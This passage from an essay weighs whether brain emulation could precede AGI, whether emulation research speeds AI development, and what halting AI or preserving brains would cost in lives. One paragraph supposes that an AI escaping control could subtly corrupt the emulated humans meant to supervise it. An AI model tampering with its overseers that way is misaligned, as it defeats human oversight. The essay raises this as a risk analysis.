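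Hanson's predictions in *The Age of Em* assume that emulations arrive long before AGI. Before anyone built AGI, emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers and take over most jobs, and the economy would have to stabilize. If AGI comes first, the book may still be useful for understanding how copied minds would behave, but the economy it describes is no longer likely.

### If AGI is only a few years away

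Shorter AGI forecasts have made some people more eager to speed up emulation. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) cited them as a reason to consider whether researchers could develop emulation or brain-computer interfaces much faster, so that software minds based on human brains would exist when AGI arrived. If these forecasts are right, that will also be much harder to achieve, because there is less time. The statistical model discussed earlier puts the chance of a human emulation before 2040 at only about 2–5%. In May 2026, the Allen Institute suggested that human brain emulation might happen "in our lifetime", but that timescale is no help if AGI arrives in 2028.

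Bostrom had already made close timing one of his conditions for promoting emulation. He thought extra investment could put emulation first only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly earlier. If AI were decades ahead, emulation research would have to speed up enormously, or AI would have to slow down.

Salamon mentioned another order, in which a limited AGI that people partly control helps create emulations, and the emulations then help build more advanced AI. This could still happen if AGI arrives soon. It would not reduce the risk from the first AGI, which people would have to manage without emulations, but it might reduce the risk from superintelligence. People would have to keep AI at a limited level until the emulations were ready, which could take years even with AGI's help.

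People would also have to trust the AI that made the emulations. An AI trying to escape control could subtly change the emulated people meant to supervise it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether an emulation is faithful. People could limit the AI to work they can check, such as tracing neurons, but more checking would slow progress. If they could already trust the AI to copy human minds unsupervised, they would have less need for emulations to supervise it.

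If AGI comes first, some dangers of emulations shrink. Companies would have little reason to breed obedient emulated workers when AI could do the same jobs more cheaply, and a dictator who wanted loyal police could use AI instead. The emulations themselves would still be in danger, because they would be at the mercy of whoever owned the computers they ran on.

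## Whether brain emulation research would help or backfire

Emulation research could change how long the gap lasts even if nobody completes an emulation before AGI. To copy a brain, scientists must learn a lot about how brains work, and AI developers could use that knowledge. AGI might then arrive sooner while uploading stayed decades away. Some researchers think this makes emulation research harmful on balance. Others think that parts of the research would make AI safer, or that AI developers will need ideas from the brain if their current methods stop working.

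### Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI

Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to bring about another. He worried that emulation was coupled to neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular brain. In 2014 he thought emulation technology would probably produce a distorted, roughly human mind before it could copy a person faithfully. He expected the research to spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced either.

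Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three routes to AGI that Eth compared. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align. It also would not inherit a particular person's values, which is the main attraction of an emulation. Engineers might copy how a brain learns without copying whatever makes people care about one another.

When Bostrom compared one dangerous transition with two, he assumed that emulation would come first. If emulation research is strongly coupled to neuromorphic AI, people who push for emulation might get that kind of AI instead. They would then face AGI sooner, with no emulations to help them.

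### The argument that emulation research is harmful by default

A 2026 essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, extends this worry to almost all research aimed at emulating a person. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be very helpful, because the emulated person could become smarter and then find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. The author objects to what researchers would have to produce first.

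1. Scientists cannot jump from nothing to a whole brain. On the way they will make partial emulations, which are working models of some of the brain's mechanisms, or at least the tools to build them. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, even though it could not think or speak.
2. If a partial emulation captures nothing powerful, the project has not got far. If it does capture something powerful, AI developers will want it.
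3. AI developers are better than anyone else at turning such discoveries into more capable AI.
4. More capable AI would arrive sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

The research therefore does not become steadily more valuable as it progresses. The author thinks that solving almost all of the problems would be great, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be "quite bad". Most projects that made any progress would end up in that range.

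A rough calculation shows how much depends on finishing. Suppose a project's partial results do an amount of harm *H*, a finished emulation would do an amount of good *B*, and the project has a chance *p* of finishing in time to matter. The project is worth funding only if

*pB* > *H*.

If *p* is 5%, a finished emulation would have to do more than 20 times as much good as the partial results do harm.

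The author bases part of the argument on the history of AI safety research. Researchers trying to make AI safe had to study how powerful AI might work, and the author thinks their published results sped up AI without making it safe. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the author had co-written a well-known theoretical paper on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The author agreed that the paper probably should not have been published. By that standard, much other safety research should also have stayed private.

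### Why filling the gaps with machine learning makes the copy less human

Researchers don't expect to record every neuron in a human brain, so those building an emulation would be tempted to fill the gaps in their data with machine learning. They would leave the unknown parts of the model adjustable and train it until it performed well.

Many different mechanisms can perform a task well, and training only has to find one of them, which may not be the brain's. Testing whether a model is useful is also much easier than testing whether it works as a particular person's brain does. The author imagines a model that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because it learns by rules that no human brain uses. Each round of training could make the model more capable but less like a person. The project would also have shown AI companies how to build a model from whatever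 scientists have recovered from the brain and train the rest.

The fly vision model built by Lappalainen and colleagues is a small example. Some trained versions got one cell type's preferred direction wrong and still did the task almost as well as the others. The researchers could spot the mistake because other scientists had measured the cell in living flies, but nobody has comparable measurements of the circuits behind a person's conscience.

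A project could avoid this by copying only the brain's fast electrical activity and leaving out the slower molecular changes that store new memories. AI developers would then gain no new learning rules. But the copy could not form lasting memories or new concepts, and the author thinks one that stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a language model.

Commenters asked how long a copy would have to stay accurate if large teams of copies passed their work on to fresh ones. The author was quite sceptical that two minutes would be enough and still doubted 30 minutes, but thought five to ten hours was just about plausible and a month was probably enough. If these guesses are right, a useful copy would probably need at least some of the learning rules that make partial emulations dangerous.

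Another commenter proposed starting with mice and small primates, since an emulated mouse would not take over the world however long it ran. The author replied that while the project moved on to larger brains, someone else could add many more neurons to the mouse's cortex in software and train it. Nobody knows whether this would produce a powerful learner or just an expensive AI that is worse than those companies already have.

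### Why the author doubts a secret project

A project that kept everything secret until it had a finished emulation would avoid helping AI companies. The author finds such secrecy implausible because the work would take many years and a large staff. People who left would take their knowledge with them, and outsiders who heard only that a method worked would be more likely to reinvent it.

The researchers could also try to copy a brain without understanding it. A machine that recorded the position of every atom might in principle allow this, but the author expects any project to need shortcuts, such as simplified neurons and small test models, which are partial emulations. Even pure copying would not avoid the problem, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and could probably have done so much earlier.

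The author allows for exceptions. Emulation research might be worthwhile if a copy of the brain's electrical activity turned out to be easy to make and already useful, or if AI developers could do much less with partial emulations than the author fears. Mapping that does not try to uncover the brain's learning algorithm might also help more than it hurts. And if another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI, an emulation project could add little to the danger, and it might make sense to race to finish it.

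### The case for mapping the brain's motives

The exception for mapping comes from an argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) divides the brain into two kinds of system. The cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem do other things, such as producing basic drives like hunger and, he thinks, the social instincts behind compassion.

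Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later. If they understand the algorithms first, people could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate, even if they wanted to. He thinks neuroscience is heading that way, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

He expects better maps to help with the drives much more than with the learning algorithms. In machine learning terms, a map of the cortex mainly shows a trained model's parameters and gives only indirect evidence of how the training worked. The cortex also has a fairly uniform structure, so researchers can learn much of what a complete map would show from the small samples they already have. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, which researchers have to examine one by one.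 In the discussion of the 2026 essay, a commenter who shared this view estimated that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of a few thousand relevant cell groups each year. At that rate, the work would take centuries. Researchers could use a map to choose which circuits to study first, though it would not explain how they work.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the cubic-millimetre maps made so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Developers currently train language models partly on whether people approve of their answers, which shapes what the models do but may leave their internal drives unchanged. Studying the circuits that make people sociable might reveal better goals to train AI on.

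This would be most useful if AGI resembled a brain. Byrnes works on that possibility, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* he discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. In 2023 he expected language models to plateau before they could radically transform the world. That looks less likely now, given the forecasts that AI will beat top experts within a few years. If AGI grows out of language models, someone will have to translate what the hypothalamus does into a very different kind of system, and nobody has shown how to do that.

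Timing is another problem. Byrnes hoped for complete maps of primate brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The commenter who defended mapping now talks of a basic human map in about 2040 or 2050, or later. Laboratories could map a mouse's hypothalamus much sooner, but Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

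The essay's author doubts that such work would solve the safety problem even if it succeeded. The author thinks researchers must understand how intelligence works at its core to know what an AI will value after it changes itself, and that research that avoids this question to stay safe will miss the answer. The commenter replied that parents don't need a theory of how their children's values will develop to raise decent people. The author answered that children start with human values because they are human, whereas an AI built from scratch does not.

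The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The commenter accepted the essay's main point, that a project to emulate a whole person would be harmful. Byrnes thought it unrealistic to expect emulation before AGI, because scientists trying to emulate a brain would first learn enough to build a brain-like AGI. They disagree about whether someone can map the brain without moving toward brain-like AGI, and about how much earlier they would accept AGI in exchange for knowledge about safety.

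Byrnes also explained why uploading might take years longer even after scientists had brain-like AGI and a human connectome on a hard drive. An AGI developer could replace a poorly understood part of the brain with an artificial one, but an emulation has to reproduce the original. The most efficient way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might store memories in a different format, and translating a person's memories into it could lose some of them. A connectome might also leave out information that the person's memories depend on. And an adult brain has spent decades adapting to its own body, so it might need time to adjust to another. Spillover could therefore bring AGI earlier without bringing uploading any earlier.

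### Emulation as a hedge against a slowdown in AI

Others see the flow of ideas from brains to AI as a reason to fund emulation. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected AI to progress unusually fast in the 2020s because companies were making gains they could make only once. They could raise spending from a million dollars for a model to $100 billion or even $1 trillion for a computing cluster, but not much further, and they could redesign chips for AI only once. If this did not produce AGI by the early 2030s, he expected progress to become much slower.

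Koene thought developers would then need new algorithms and might have to get them from the brain. In his view, people who began working on emulation now would have those insights ready. He preferred emulation to ordinary neuroscience because intelligence may depend on how several algorithms in different brain regions work together, which studies of one region would miss. Detailed scans of a particular brain would also let researchers follow a single thought through the circuits that produced it, instead of relying on correlations.

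Koene wrote that the answer would be clear within a few years. Two and a half years later, the slowdown has not come. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up instead, mostly because of help from AI. That help also weakens the second half of his argument, because if developers do run short of ideas, AI may find new algorithms without studying brains. The case for the hedge is much weaker than it was in 2024, though the question is not quite settled, since companies have not yet reached the spending limit that Aschenbrenner described.

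Koene treated emulation research as insurance against a failure to reach AGI, because it could supply brain algorithms for AI. Bostrom worries about a different danger. Someone who fears AGI would regard those algorithms as harmful, because they could cut short a slowdown that would otherwise be a welcome chance to work on safety.

### Evidence of spillover

Neuroscience does not seem to have contributed much to the latest AI systems. Early researchers took the basic idea of artificial neural networks from the brain, but even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that not much seems to have come to AI from neuroscience. In brain mapping, AI is helping neuroscience, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that it will drive much of the field's further progress. No one appears to have measured the influence in either direction.

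The comparisons of real and shuffled fly wiring give more direct evidence. Trained networks gained little clear advantage from the real wiring. If copying a brain's wiring made AI much better, these comparisons should have shown some sign of it. But the networks did not use the fly's own learning rules, and developers of general AI may have little to learn from a fly's brain.

The paper explains the lack of spillover by saying that neuroscientists have not yet learned enough for anyone to use. This is plausible, but it means that the past record fits both the view that partial emulations are dangerous and the view that they are harmless, since even dangerous ones should have little effect until researchers recover something important.

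Investors are willing to fund the search. The startup Flourish has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is more than three times the budget of the US programme BRAIN CONNECTS. Flourish plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, repeating groups of neurons that researchers think are important in processing information. Its long-term aim is to find the brain's core algorithm and build AI from it, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

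The Astera Institute, a research organisation, has similar plans. Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience, and McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced over $1 billion in the coming decade for brain-inspired AGI. The two teams will work closely together, and Astera expects principles found in the brain to guide its AI models. Eon, an emulation company, has the same interest. When Andregg announced its virtual fly, he listed discovering the intelligence algorithms that evolution had invented as one of three uses for emulation.

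These companies are evidence that AI developers would use what emulation researchers discovered, but not that the discoveries would bring AGI much closer. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough by about 2031, and AGI may already exist by then. The company mainly promises efficiency. It says a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. Cheaper AI would still matter for safety, because developers could run many more copies for the same money.

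If these companies are looking for the brain's algorithms anyway, one more emulation project might make little difference. The essay's author replies that an unusually talented team could still find something the others would have missed.

### Which research each side would fund

The table applies the three arguments to different kinds of research. The entries for brain preservation and some of those for neuron models are inferences from the arguments.

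| Research | If the net-harm argument is right | If Byrnes is right | If Koene is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping brain wiring | Perhaps, but not as part of a project to emulate a person | Yes, especially the hypothalamus and brainstem | Yes, across the whole brain |
| Preserving brains | Yes, since it reveals little about how they compute | Yes, for the same reason | Of little use for AI |
| Detailed models of neurons | No, since an accurate one is a partial emulation | Where they help to explain drives | Yes |
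| Rules by which neurons learn | No, these are the most dangerous | Not yet, the later the better | Yes, these could be the main benefit |

Someone unsure which argument is right could still fund maps of the brain's deeper structures. Byrnes and Koene both favour such maps, and the essay objects to them less than to research on learning.

### Whether spillover matters if AGI is close

The essay's author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, but acknowledges that hardly anyone agrees. In that time, a discovery about how the cortex learns could bring AGI forward by years. If AGI arrives around 2028, neuroscientists have little time to discover anything that would change the date. The harm *H* in the formula would be small, but so would *p*, since almost nobody expects a human emulation by then. Emulation research would do little damage before AGI, but it also wouldn't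 provide emulations to help with it.

Spillover would matter much more if governments paused AI development. One commenter thought it was irrelevant with or without a ban, because without one companies would reach superintelligence anyway, and with one they could not use the discoveries. The author replied that a ban would be hard to maintain if researchers kept finding powerful algorithms that anyone could try on modest computers, and that emulation research would produce such algorithms. But emulation would also be most valuable during a pause. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that funding emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective, partly because most of the benefit depends on a worldwide pause long enough for the technology to mature. A government that wanted emulations to arrive during a pause would therefore have to allow some of the research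 most likely to undermine the pause.

People who mainly want a shorter gap face a similar conflict even without a pause. They would save the most time by starting now on the slow experiments that AGI could not speed up much, such as measuring how synapses change over weeks as an animal learns. Those experiments are also the most likely to reveal the brain's learning rules.

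## Policy proposals: delaying AGI and preserving brains

If AGI comes before brain uploading, it could kill people before they can upload, or they could die of illness or old age while they wait. Some researchers want to postpone AGI until people can upload or become more intelligent. Others want to preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime. The main objection to postponing AGI is that people would die waiting for its benefits, and preservation might save some of them.

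### Halting AI until people are smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He later concluded that such AI would probably kill everyone, and in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI's 2024 strategy update reported that he and his colleague Nate Soares think people at their present level of intelligence should not even attempt to align AI. They would rather enhance people first, for instance by uploading them, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

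Soares also thought this would make a halt easier to manage, because regulators might struggle to tell when AI development was safe to resume, while success at emulation or enhancement would be clearer. That is doubtful for emulation, since there is no agreed test of whether a copy is faithful.

According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI wants international agreements to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

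More recently, Yudkowsky and Soares have put more weight on biotechnology than on uploading as a way to make humans smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to alignment from a merely convincing one. Scientists normally learn which ideas work by failing and trying again, but a failure with superintelligence might kill everyone. People somewhat smarter than Einstein might notice their own mistakes before they cause a failure, and would still have human motives.

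*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists several methods, including selecting or editing embryos, editing the genes of adult brains, and brain-computer interfaces. Embryo selection would be slow even if it worked today, because the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are very uncertain whether enhancement would work. They also say that AI development has to halt first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the alignment problem.

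### What a halt would involve

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. People could still use existing AI and develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

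The treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a permitted training run of 10^24 calculations could produce a model that would take about 6 × 10^28 calculations to train today.

They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they plan for a halt that could last decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had been succeeding for years and agreed on methods that work. The suggested conditions don't include uploading, so AGI could still arrive before uploading when the halt ended.

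Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted AGI development, it could gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

The draft may also be going out of date. It mainly controls how developers train models, but Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI research would also require more invasive controls on how people run models. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, according to the METR estimate discussed earlier.

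### Whether uploading is too remote to plan around

Uploading is probably decades away, but dangerous AI may be only a few years away. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a proposal to fund research on making people smarter, argued that if AGI arrives within 15 years, human intelligence will lag behind when it matters most. The commenter favored building safe AI first and then using it to develop ways to enhance human intelligence.

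Yudkowsky and Soares would agree about the timing, which is why they want to stop AI development first. They would reject the alternative because they don't think unenhanced people can make superintelligence safe. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is.

The objection is a bigger problem for uploading than for enhancement in general. If emulation is 40 years away at today's pace, as in the earlier illustration, a halt until the first emulation would have to last through ten American presidential terms. Governments could shorten the wait by spending much more on brain mapping, and the treaty would still allow researchers to trace neurons with existing AI tools. But governments would have to begin the halt without knowing whether it would last 20 years or 80.

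Supporters of uploading could more modestly propose building up neuroscience now. A pause might be short or fragile, and neuroscientists could make good use of it only if they were already trained and equipped. Pausing later would give researchers more capable AI to help them, but Scher and colleagues would rather stop early because nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous system.

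### Weeks and months instead of decades

The slowdown AI companies are trying is far shorter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and called for companies to slow down instead.

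According to details quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

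Two analyses used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these measures would slow AI: Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not given |
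| Waiting 14 days with each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Waiting 60 days, or 60–90 in Lifland's case | The same AI arrives 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The six-week delay has even less effect because other research at the company continues, though Lifland thinks the model used in the analyses slightly underestimates that delay. The two analyses are not independent because they share this model, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for these measures to amount to a decades-long halt.

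Amodei's proposals may not even meet his own goal. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming research only if the negotiations fail.

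Delaying AGI by a few months would hardly change the gap. Suppose, in the earlier formula, that AGI cannot speed up a fifth of emulation research but makes the rest ten times faster. Postponing AGI by five months would then shorten the gap by about six weeks and delay the first emulation by about three and a half months.

### What waiting costs in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from illness and ageing. At that rate, about 21 million people would die during a 126-day delay, almost 2.5 billion during a 40-year halt, and about 620 million during a ten-year gap between AGI and uploading.

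Only some of these deaths would count against a delay, because AGI would have to be safe and its treatments would have to arrive in time to prevent them. Amodei has said it will be possible to cure most disease in about 5 to 10 years. If AGI also stopped people from ageing, most of those alive could stay alive until uploading was possible, and the gap would matter much less. But new treatments need trials, and then more time to reach people around the world.

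In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what this toll implies for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, so people would live for an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

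Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, and that the only alternative is never to launch it. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people 60 years instead, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also counts the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the coming year. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, and some of his later models account for this reluctance.

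Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the formula and still oppose launching, because they think superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They disagree with this model mostly about the size of the risk. Their disagreement with people who put the risk at 20% is much too large to be settled by choosing between 97% and 33%.

### How long it is worth waiting

A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *n* the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has dropped to

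(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk is about 19%. That means waiting about eight months from a starting risk of 20%, or about nine years from 50%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the launch threshold rises to 69%, so someone who starts at 50% should launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths during the delay.

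In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Amodei's waiting period comes at a similar point, but it restricts only a new model's use in AI research.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to secret or military projects. Computing power might build up during the pause and make progress explosive when it ends. A pause might also never end, because if the people in charge are always healthy enough to expect decades more life, each new group will have its own reasons to wait. A halt meant to last until uploading works would be especially at risk of never ending, since it would have no end date and perhaps no agreed test of success.

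Bostrom does not draw a policy from these models, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that they do not support one by themselves. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom told critics that he would not defend its moral stance as the correct one, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view.

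### If future generations count

That stance counts only people who already exist. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had noted that this stance favours speed, as *Superintelligence 27* summarises. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had left the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later, for later work, which he might never do.

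Counting future people can reverse the answer. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A 100-year delay would use up 0.01% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. The same delay would be useless to people alive today, because nearly all of them would die before it ended.

Even the impersonal view does not favour waiting for ever, since something else could destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole. Roughly, people should stop waiting once another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk from other dangers during that year. Binder also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, so AI developers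 and the public could disagree about how long to wait if they hold different views.

### Preservation as an alternative to rushing

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist who studies brain preservation, accepts that people alive now have a strong interest in not dying, but argues that preservation could serve that interest without gambling on superintelligence. Technicians would use chemicals and cold to preserve a dying person's brain before it decays, then store it until medicine or uploading can bring the person back.

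Brain preservation depends on long-term memories and personality being stored mainly in the brain's physical structure. Some evidence for this comes from people who survive deep anaesthesia or severe cooling. Their neurons can stop firing, yet they wake with their memories and personality intact. Fixing the brain is also one of the first steps in destructive scanning, so preservation would in effect begin the upload and leave the rest for later.

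A simple change to Bostrom's first model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people who never launch superintelligence live for 40 years, are then preserved, and have a 25% chance of being revived for another 1,400 years. They can expect

40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years.

Launching now is better only if the risk of annihilation is below about 72% (1 − 390/1,400), rather than 97%. Each percentage point added to the chance of revival lowers this threshold by one point.

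The 72% is only an illustration. It assumes that everyone gets good preservation, that a revived life is as good as any other, and that an AI catastrophe would destroy the preserved brains too. It also assumes that someone could develop revival without superintelligence. If revival needs superintelligence, the 25% has to include the chance that a later launch succeeds.

Most people who worry about AI put the risk well below 72%, so this result alone would not change their minds about launching. Preservation matters more for how long they should wait. Suppose that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and that everyone who dies in the meantime has a 25% chance of revival if the launch succeeds. Preservation then raises the best delay from about eight months to about three years if the starting risk is 20%, and from about nine years to about twelve if it is 50%. If the starting risk is below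 about 14%, launching at once is still best.

Bostrom's paper reaches a similar conclusion about medicine, though it does not analyse preservation. If doctors were about to make ageing far less deadly, people could reasonably wait much longer for safe AI.

Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death drives AI companies. Their leaders are mostly middle-aged and have decades left, so he finds money and power more plausible motives. He thinks the deaths that would occur during a delay matter because they give companies a respectable reason not to slow down. Brain preservation could weaken that reason, but it would do little to slow a company that was racing for profit.

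### What the experts' odds mean

The 25% is the typical answer doctors gave when Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues surveyed them on how likely it is that a patient preserved in this way could ever be revived. In a separate survey, the same team asked neuroscientists how likely long-term memories are to survive in a well-preserved brain, and the median answer was 40%.

These answers show that many experts do not regard the idea as absurd. They are weak evidence about the true odds, because nobody has revived a preserved person, so the respondents had no track record to draw on. Doctors may also know little about connectomes or emulation. The surveys come from researchers who favour preservation, which is a reason to check how they worded the questions.

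A memory could survive in a brain that nobody ever learns to read, so the neuroscientists' 40% is not a chance of revival. The doctors judged only whether revival could ever be possible, so their answers don't account for whether the storage company would survive or whether anyone would choose to do the work. Someone who thinks a destructive upload is only a copy should also give a lower figure, unless doctors could revive the original brain.

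Decoding a memory from a preserved brain could improve on these guesses, because it would be important evidence that preservation keeps what matters. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, researchers working on the problem expect someone to do this within five years. Decoding one memory would still be far short of recovering a whole person, and nobody has yet shown that a model built from a scanned fly keeps anything the fly had learned.

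He also thinks advanced AI would find it considerably easier to upload a well-preserved brain than to reverse ageing in a living body. This is hard to accept, because an uploading team would have to get nearly everything right and might not be able to tell whether it had. Doctors could test anti-ageing treatments one at a time and measure whether patients got healthier. The advantage of preserving a brain is that it gives researchers more time, possibly centuries, than an ageing person has left.

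### Why preservation might help few people

Preservation in practice may be much worse than the survey questions assumed. Brains start to decay soon after the blood stops flowing, and many people die suddenly or far from anyone who could preserve them. Dementia may destroy memories before death. Even with a perfectly preserved brain, scientists could no longer record living activity or add protein barcodes, so they would have to infer how the brain worked from its structure alone.

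Cost and demand are further obstacles. If preserving a brain cost $10,000, doing it for everyone who dies would cost about $620 billion a year, not including storage. Very few people choose preservation now. Some have religious objections, some do not want to wake up among strangers, and many don't believe it will work. A successful experiment on memory might persuade the last group but probably not the others.

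The organizations storing the brains, and the money and laws protecting the brains, must also last until the gap ends. If 1% of stored brains were lost each year through bankruptcy, war or neglect, about 90% would remain after ten years and 67% after 40. The table applies these obstacles to the 25% one at a time. The figures for quality, storage and uptake are only illustrative.

| Assumption added | Average chance of revival | Break-even risk of annihilation |
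|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets good preservation | 25% | 72% |
| Only half of the brains are in good condition | 12.5% | 85% |
| Storage loses 1% of brains a year for 40 years | 8.4% | 89% |
| Only one person in ten chooses preservation | 0.8% | 96% |

With all four assumptions, the break-even risk is almost back to Bostrom's 97%. Preservation could still matter a great deal to someone who chose it, but it would change the calculation for society only if it became a normal part of dying.

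Preserved people would also need someone to want to revive them. Chalmers raised this problem about people reconstructed from records. Everyone who knew them might be dead by the time revival was possible. A preservation company could set aside money for revival and appoint trustees to act for its patients, but the patients could not object if the trustees changed their minds.
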